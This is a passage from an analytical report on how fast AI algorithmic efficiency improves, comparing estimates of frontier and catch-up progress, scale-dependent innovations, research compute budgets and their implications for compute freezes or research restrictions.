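The estimate that pools all models is probably too low. Models with more compute also tended to have newer methods, so part of the benefit of those methods gets counted as a benefit of compute. The regression includes release dates to correct for this, but dates and compute are too closely correlated for it to separate their effects reliably.

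The direct comparison finds the first model to reach a narrow band of capability and measures how quickly later models reach the same band with less compute, which avoids estimating a slope. But each band contains few models, and differences between companies can look like progress over time. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore use this method only as a rough check.

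Differences between companies are also a problem for the more elaborate statistical models, many of which assume that all developers have equally good methods on a given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill, who used a similar framework to forecast time horizons, has argued that this assumption could bias the estimates in either direction. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, researchers will overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate algorithmic progress. If developers with less compute have better methods, the bias is reversed. Whitfill's calculations suggest that the true growth rate, measured logarithmically, could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. A tripling every year would then become an annual gain of about 13%.

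Another common assumption is that better methods help equally at every scale. If some gains are scale-dependent, the slope should become steeper over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested for this with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The estimated slope was steeper in every later period than in the year to September 2023, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the slope changed.

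### How quickly others can catch up

Estimated rates of algorithmic progress are much higher when they cover only the training compute needed to match an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that this compute fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. He set a threshold every 5 points. For each threshold, he identified the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He fitted a line through these models on a logarithmic scale to estimate how much the compute needed to reach the threshold fell each year.

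The results ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. Scher also calculated an average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted more. This average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Without the 30,000-fold result, at the 45-point threshold, it would be about 25-fold.

The first model to pass that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Methods didn't improve that much in a week. One commenter argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, both of which he considered inefficient. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that his criticism had been too strong but still preferred the median, which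 seems the safer figure. Even the median involves some extrapolation, because every threshold from 30 points upward covers less than nine months of data.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a high estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on benchmarks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the newer model reasoned at length before answering, which made it more expensive to run. But the two models were about equally capable even before post-training, so reasoning can't account for all of the savings in training compute.

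Taking other research into account, Scher estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score would fall 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher expected some model to score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP within a year. The commenter, who had called his method unreliable, predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of almost 13-fold. They disagreed much more about the method than about how fast compute needs were falling.

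### Why the estimates are so far apart

The 2024 study and Scher's analysis differ most obviously in what they count as progress. Scher measures catch-up progress, while the 2024 study comes closer to measuring frontier progress, in which better methods let the leading developers build more capable models than any before. Catching up is usually easier because followers can adopt proven methods and learn from the leader's model.

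Followers can learn from a stronger model through *distillation*, which means training a model on the stronger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a 2018 language model, with 3% of the training compute. Distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist, and the leading developer has no stronger model to copy. It looks like a huge gain in efficiency because estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Scher includes distilled models because followers will use whatever models they can get. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude them from their main estimate, but including them only changes it from sixfold to fivefold. Distillation may therefore explain less of the gap than expected, although companies often don't disclose it, so nobody can reliably separate distilled models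 from the rest.

Post-training also raises the later figures. The 2024 study left it out, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Part of this gain comes from using more compute for every answer, so it isn't a saving of compute. Scher's figures generally leave out both this extra compute and the compute used in post-training. He considers the omissions minor for most of the models he studied, but they matter more for the newest models because developers now spend much more on post-training.

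Better data may account for more of the measured progress than better algorithms do. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain every year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that the differences in architecture and training algorithms could explain a factor that large. Developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and synthetic, model-generated data, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on data. If data quality is the main source of progress, restricting only research into architectures and training algorithms would miss much of what makes models more efficient.

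Some of the apparent progress may come from training aimed at particular benchmarks. Scher's index heavily weights tasks in which a model operates software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. This makes older models look worse and catch-up progress look faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing models' scores on benchmarks for which leading companies had reported results with their scores on other benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, less than a quarter of a year's progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test would miss training that raised scores on both groups.

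Estimates of efficiency progress published in 2026 still disagree. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. He is mainly interested in inference, so he gives priority to the estimate based on the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a given score on a science benchmark. He says published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

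Several well-known estimates are close to three- or fourfold a year, but they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 2024 study's halving time of about 8 months, Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate derived from the prices of open-weight models. The study measured pretraining, Amodei gave an insider's impression, and the prices reflect the cost of running models. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that any one of these quantities is growing threefold.

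### Which figure matters for which goal

For a delay of a year or two among the leading developers, the relevant rate is progress at the frontier, including post-training. The 2024 figure of threefold is probably too low because it covers only pretraining, and Scher's figures are too high because they include the advantages of following the leaders. The sixfold estimate and Epoch AI's tenfold guess come closer to measuring this rate, but both have very wide ranges. Tadepalli's figure is relevant to the narrower question of how much more research AI systems could do on a fixed number of chips.

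Catch-up progress matters most when the aim is to stop a known dangerous capability from spreading widely. Suppose a model takes 30,000 H100s about three months to train. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, matching the model two years later would take about 3,300 chips. At 16-fold a year, it would take fewer than 120, which is within reach of thousands of organisations. Developers can slow followers down by limiting access to their models, because distilling a model requires access to it or its outputs. As an example, Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

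Barnett's range for the erosion of training thresholds, 3-fold to 60-fold, runs from the 2024 study's frontier figure to Scher's catch-up figure. The higher rates are relevant to the risk that small, unmonitored clusters will reproduce a dangerous model that already exists, but they are a poor guide to how soon a developer that stays below the threshold could build something more dangerous than any existing model.

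None of these figures is a sound basis for planning a halt that lasts decades. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency triples each year when it projects the growth of effective compute, but it also cites the sixfold estimate. Using that estimate instead would raise the result about a thousandfold over ten years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues caution against extending their own trend this far. It implies a 22,000-fold gain from methods between 2014 and 2023, but they found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data and no compelling evidence that very small models could match much larger ones.

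## Training experiments on which gains need large scale

It is hard to separate the effects of better methods and more compute in historical data because the two grew together. Training experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose both. They train a model with and without an innovation and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same error. The ratio of the two amounts is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. Repeating the comparison at several sizes shows whether the gain grows, shrinks or stays the same as training runs get larger.

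In these experiments, progress in small models was much slower than the historical estimates imply. This suggests that a freeze on chips would slow AI more than the simplest growth model predicts, and that a freeze on research would slow it less.

### Small gains in small models

The most detailed experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and swapped its components for older ones, one at a time. None of the changes made a large difference:

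| Newer component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the model's internal values before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a modern optimiser, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
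| Newer schedules for the size of each training adjustment | less than 1.05× |

The gains also overlap. Based on the individual results, putting four older components into the same model should have reduced efficiency 3.55-fold, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. An old component probably performs worse in a modern model than it did with the parts it was designed to work with, so testing components one at a time exaggerates their importance.

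The team also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that transformers replaced, and found the transformer 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Published results suggested that innovations the team didn't test would add less than another tenfold gain. Together, these gains come to less than 100-fold in small models, whereas the trend estimated by Ho and colleagues implies 22,000-fold.

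### Two scaling curves with different slopes

The gap makes sense if some innovations help large models far more than small ones. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. They then fitted a curve to the best results for each design:

LSTM: extra error = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: extra error = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

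Here C is training compute in FLOP, and extra error is the prediction error above 1.9, the estimated minimum for any model. The minimum is above zero because text is never fully predictable. On a graph with logarithmic axes, both curves are straight lines, and the transformer's falls more steeply.

Suppose someone trains an LSTM with 10¹⁶ FLOP. The first formula gives an extra error of 3.36. Setting the second formula equal to 3.36 and solving for C gives 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the transformer does as well with a seventh of the compute. The same calculation at larger scales gives very different answers:

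| Compute used by the LSTM | Extra error | Compute a transformer needs to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | about 7× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | about 90× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.98 | 8 × 10²⁰ | about 1,200× |

Every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain. A researcher who could do only the smallest run would see a useful improvement but would not know how important it would become. However, only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. The other two are extrapolations, which hold only if the lines stay straight.

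Because the slopes differ, the measured historical rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.2-fold annual growth in frontier compute. At the fitted slopes, that growth raises the transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 50% a year, even if nobody improves the transformer. This would appear as steady algorithmic progress in a study that compares new models with LSTMs, but not in one that compares them with earlier transformers.

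Most of the other innovations showed no such pattern. The transformer with four older components had a slope of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and the choice of optimiser made little difference to the slope either.

### Accounting for the historical gain

The second scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team used the Chinchilla model to show that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of this correction, without training models. The formula gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.4-fold at 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³, so the earlier advice did little harm until training runs became large.

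The November 2025 version of the paper combined these results into a total gain of 6,930-fold by 2023. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for 2,700-fold and everything else for only 2.6-fold. A revision in November 2026 roughly halved the total to 3,360-fold, made up as follows:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction;
- 2.6-fold from methods that the team treats as independent of scale.

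On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes still make up 88% of the total. The revised figure is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. Better data and many minor innovations could account for the difference.

Even the 2.6-fold remainder may depend on scale. It includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which pass each word through only some of the model's parameters. The team took the twofold figure from earlier literature. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites two later studies in which the gain from these designs grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, almost all of the total gain depends on scale.

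The totals are uncertain because the experiments used at most around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the leading models of 2023 took about a hundred million times more. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM's slope is the less certain of the two, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the same effort might have found settings that made LSTMs scale better. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant the team tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than any of the totals.

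### Sorting innovations into two groups

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. It first uses published results to estimate their gains, and the largest tended to come from compute-dependent innovations. Among these, the transformer had an estimated gain of 20-fold to 50-fold, mixture-of-experts designs 7-fold to 11-fold, and sparse attention, in which the model relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, about 5-fold to 7-fold. Rotary encoding and layer normalisation, both compute-independent, had estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each.

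The team then trained small models modelled on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 in these results means that the method made training less efficient:

| Method | Group | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
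| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory needed to run a model | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

This experiment is much weaker evidence than the LSTM comparison. The compute-dependent methods stopped hurting performance in the larger model but never improved it, so the experiment didn't observe the benefit that defines the group. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half in the larger model. The two model sizes are too close together to show whether either pattern continues. The experiment also didn't compare the transformer with an older design or test any mixture-of-experts designs.

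Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but couldn't stop all of it, because some methods work even in small models. That conclusion is sound, but it gives little indication of how much progress would continue.

A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay based on the study, disputed its claim that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop, saying that researchers first developed all three at tiny scale. The paper classifies methods by the scale at which they produce gains, and accepts that researchers may discover them in small runs. A cap on large training runs may therefore prevent developers from benefiting from the next advance like the transformer without preventing anyone from finding it, in which case the benefit would arrive when the cap ended.

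### Better data at small scale

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that varied the training data, which neither of these studies did. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team took a publicly documented model design and a public collection of training text. It trained models on different combinations of these designs and datasets, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

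Over six years, newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Using both together brought a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The combined gain is about a third of the product of the separate gains, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that improvements overlap. The yearly rate is also only about half the threefold rate from the historical statistics.

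The result may not hold for large models. Much research on model design has aimed to keep very large training runs from failing or becoming impossibly slow, which has little value in a small run. Careful data filtering may help small models more, because they only have the capacity to learn from the best text. A large model can learn from far more text and may do worse if filtering leaves too little. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The experiment therefore probably understates how much model design contributed at the frontier and overstates how much filtering did.

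### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest seems to show much faster progress on a single machine. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants race to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed error on eight H100s. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In June, Wang (2026) reported a new record of 77.34 seconds, which brings the total speedup to about 35-fold.

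Most of the speedup came from methods that already existed. METR traced every record up to March 2026 to its source and found that ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3-fold, and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6-fold. One record gained 30% from adopting a newly released piece of software. The contest also measures time, so keeping the chips busier helps even if the model needs just as many operations. In two analyses METR cites of progress since GPT-2 in 2019, the number of operations needed fell about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year. This rate is close to the podcast's 1.57-fold, and it shows how quickly methods improve at small scale much better than the contest's headline speedup does.

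Even so, the contest has produced at least one innovation that matters at the frontier. A participant invented the Muon optimiser for the third record, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. A limit on large training runs would not have prevented its discovery. It is unclear whether many of the other tricks transfer to much larger models. METR says that training a model with 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. A related contest, nanochat, accepts only changes that work in models of several depths, which suggests that its organisers see tricks tuned to a single size as a problem.

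Small experiments can also use a lot of compute in total. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser. They did about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours on H200 chips, the same as running about 40 chips constantly. The best result cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. This was a lot of compute for a small improvement, but a limit on large clusters would not affect experiments that use so few chips.

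### How the results change the two options

Under a compute freeze, developers would keep the efficiency they already gain from transformers, but that gain would stop growing. Forethought estimates the size of this effect using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, methods became 21,400 times as efficient at the scale of the leading models, with efficiency doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become only 155 times as efficient, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months.

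On a logarithmic scale, then, about half of the measured algorithmic progress came from growth in compute. Applying this to the earlier example, in which compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, changes the comparison considerably:

| Estimate | If methods help equally at every scale | If half the gain in methods depends on growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| Growth lost by freezing compute | 59% | about 80% |
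| Growth lost by freezing research | 41% | about 20% |
| Time that a former year's progress takes under a compute freeze | 2.5 years | about 5 years |

These figures are rough. Almost all of the half that remains at constant compute comes from a single event, the switch to transformers, rather than from steady improvement. Progress during a freeze could be much slower than the table suggests if no discovery of that size follows, and faster if one does. Researchers confined to small runs would also look harder for methods that work at small scale, and experiments on past innovations cannot measure that effect.

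Forethought concludes that governments have less need to restrict research if they cap training runs, because the cap loses its effect more slowly than the usual estimate of threefold yearly efficiency gains implies. At 1.6-fold a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 950 after five years, compared with 41 at threefold. But the 1.6-fold rate comes from small models, and nobody has measured the equivalent rate at 10²⁵ FLOP. The rate also excludes distillation and post-training, so catch-up progress could be much faster.

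If compute keeps growing, restrictions on research would achieve less than people expect. Known methods would keep producing gains, and new methods that depend on scale would become easier to notice. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by now, even a badly built one would obviously outperform an LSTM on today's clusters. A delayed discovery would also bring a larger gain immediately. This is a good argument against relying on research restrictions alone, although it assumes that future innovations will resemble the transformer.

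### Reinforcement learning and inference

All of this evidence concerns pretraining. Forethought expects reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, to depend on scale too. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the successful behaviour, and small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. But no study has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Such a study would be hard to design, since the main benefit of reinforcement learning may be better performance on unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no accepted way to measure that.

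Comparisons of training compute also miss methods that reduce the compute needed to run finished models. Multi-query attention brought almost no gain in training, but Sanderson and colleagues cite a test in which it made generating text about 12 times faster. Under a freeze on chips, a speedup like that would let a developer serve the same customers with fewer chips and use the rest for research, or run many more AI agents on the same chips.

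## How much compute algorithmic research uses

If researchers need large numbers of chips to find better methods, a government that controls chips also controls much of the research. Leading laboratories use most of their compute for research and training, so a chip shortage would affect them. But some important discoveries took very little compute, and economists disagree about how far clever researchers could make up for running fewer experiments.

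### What laboratories spend on research

Final training runs, the ones that produce a released model, use a small part of a developer's research and development compute. Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024 from press reports that the company had spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which put the full research cost at $2 billion and the total for research and development at $5 billion.

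It then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of the total. Even at the top of all three ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The spending figures are less certain, because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter.

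Two Chinese companies that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 show a similar pattern, though their research compute budgets were only $141 million (MiniMax) and $216 million (Z.ai). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments at various sizes, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed than of spending, because chips sit idle between runs and when jobs fail.

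A training threshold therefore does not restrict most research compute. If OpenAI had been unable to do any final training runs in 2024, it could have used those chips for experiments instead, increasing its compute for experiments by about 11%.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, about five times as much as a year earlier.

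These budgets also limit how much research compute a laboratory could gain by turning customers away:

| Developer and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving users | Largest possible rise in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.4× |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 1.7× |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $5.9 billion | $3.0 billion | 1.5× |

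The 2025 row uses figures that Epoch AI derived from press reports. The last column assumes that the company stops serving users altogether and that every chip suits research equally well, so the real gain would be smaller.

This affects how soon a freeze on new supply would slow research. In the growth model's example, a company moved chips from customers to experiments and increased its research compute fivefold. If compute was the only input, this kept methods ahead of their old trend for more than two years. With a 1.5-fold increase, methods fall behind the trend after about eight months. A laboratory could delay this by renting chips from other owners. Anthropic already rents chips on a large scale, including Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI under a contract worth up to $120.5 billion. A freeze on chip sales wouldn't prevent such deals, so the leading laboratories could keep adding compute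 while everyone else had less.

Their compute is also growing so fast that a freeze would soon make a large difference. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Large compute budgets suggest what companies think an extra experiment is worth, but they don't prove that research needs this much compute, since a company with plenty of chips will run experiments of modest value. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of the research budget equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted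 for the other two-thirds, a 1% cut in compute would reduce research effort by about 0.67%. A fivefold cut would slow research by a factor of 5^0.67, or 2.9, if the shares stayed the same. Whether they would after such a large change is the main uncertainty in the econometric evidence.

### What individual discoveries cost

Companies' research budgets include spending on ideas that fail. Barnett's earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), instead examines the compute used to develop innovations that succeeded. It catalogues the pretraining methods in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the three earlier models they were based on. All five were among the most capable open models when they were released, and their developers published unusually detailed accounts of the training. The catalogue also includes older innovations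 that inspired a method, if the developers cited them.

For each innovation, Barnett tried to estimate the total operations used to develop it and the speed of the hardware, because a government could cap either one. For the transformer, for example, he added up the operations for every model trained for the original paper, including *ablations*, which are test runs that remove one component to see whether it matters. When papers lacked the details he needed, he got some of the figures from their authors.

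Some of the innovations took a negligible amount of compute. A researcher can derive a better formula on paper, or test it on a model so small that no plausible chip control would prevent the test. The Muon optimiser, for example, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which a run took at most 45 minutes on eight H100s. That is six chip-hours, which would have cost about $12 at the market price in 2024. A hundred failed attempts would have cost about $1,200.

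Other kinds of innovation in the catalogue need more compute. Scaling laws come from training many models of different sizes, and techniques for spreading a training run over thousands of chips are hard to test without that many chips. A chip limit would restrict research in these two categories most, although a developer without a large cluster would also have less use for the results.

A catalogue of successes probably understates how much compute research needs. It leaves out the ideas that other teams tried and abandoned, and the tests that Meta and DeepSeek ran before they trusted someone else's method in an expensive training run. This omitted work may account for most of the compute used in research, given that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. But researchers also tend to use whatever compute they have, so a discovery may have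 required less than they used.

The catalogue also covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, needs compute both to generate the model's attempts and to learn from them. The compute needed to invent a better optimiser is therefore weak evidence of how much is needed to improve reinforcement learning.

If a government sharply cut the number of chips to slow research, researchers could still develop plenty of ideas and run small experiments, but they would have trouble finding out which ideas work in large models.

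### Whether researchers can make up for missing experiments

With fewer chips, researchers could design their experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how well one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 2. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

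In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first equation is:

ln(research compute ÷ labour) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, well into the range for substitutes.

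The second version assumes that a useful experiment has to grow with the leading models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs, so if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Each operation became cheaper, but the leading models grew so much that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so the natural reading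 is that the two are almost perfect complements.

To see how much this matters, suppose experiments and labour have equal weight, and research effort is 1 before anything changes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Experiments cut to a fifth | Ten times as much labour | Both changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 0.54 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

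In the top row, a large supply of AI researchers more than makes up for losing four-fifths of the experiments, but in the bottom row the extra researchers make no difference.

The data cannot show which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took one reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption is harmless if the true ratio was constant, even at a different level, but not if it changed over time. It is especially damaging to the second version because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is the input they meant to study with that equation. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The second equation also controls for training compute, which under their assumption is three times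 research compute, so only the number of employees is left to explain.

Other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1 and therefore on the side of complements.

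In the version of the model behind the second result, a freeze on chips prevents AI researchers from speeding up research but doesn't slow research below its existing pace in the short run. People often cite this result as a reason to think that controlling chips would be enough, but it supports only this narrower claim. A freeze would stop both research compute and the leading models from growing, so a laboratory could still run the same number of near-frontier experiments. To cut that number, a policy would have to reduce research compute while developers kept training models at the old scale.

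### How much a fivefold cut would slow research

The statistics can't settle the question, so the main alternative is expert judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if people do the research, and about 3.5 if AI systems do.

The estimate for human researchers is close to a square-root rule, in which the pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute. With a fifth of the compute, research would run at 45% of its former speed, as in the middle row of the table. Halving compute would slow research by a factor of 1.4, and a hundredfold cut would slow it by a factor of 10. If the efficiency of methods had been tripling every year, a fivefold cut in compute would reduce the gain to about 1.6-fold a year.

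A cut of this size is less drastic than it sounds. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold in a year, so a one-year freeze would leave it with about a fifth of the research compute it would otherwise have had. This comparison is rough because the price of compute changes, but the order of magnitude is right for a laboratory growing this fast. If a laboratory's research compute doubles every year, a freeze would have to last more than two years to have the same effect.

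Greenblatt's figure of 2 is somewhat lower than the 2.9 implied by the budget shares, but the difference means little because the first is a researcher's judgement and the second relies on an old salary estimate. Better evidence would be inexpensive to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Laboratories could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and numbers of researchers, though this would cost more.

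### When chips also supply the researchers

All of these estimates treat labour as something that exists apart from chips. That was reasonable until 2024, but AI systems now do a growing part of the work, and they run on the same chips as the experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a simple formula for the labour they supply:

number of AI researchers = chips used to run them × efficiency of methods ÷ compute needed per researcher

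The formula describes a future AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. Current systems can't, but they already do a lot of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. In October, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was doubling roughly every month.

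These figures measure how much agents run, not how much they discover. In the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. It calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

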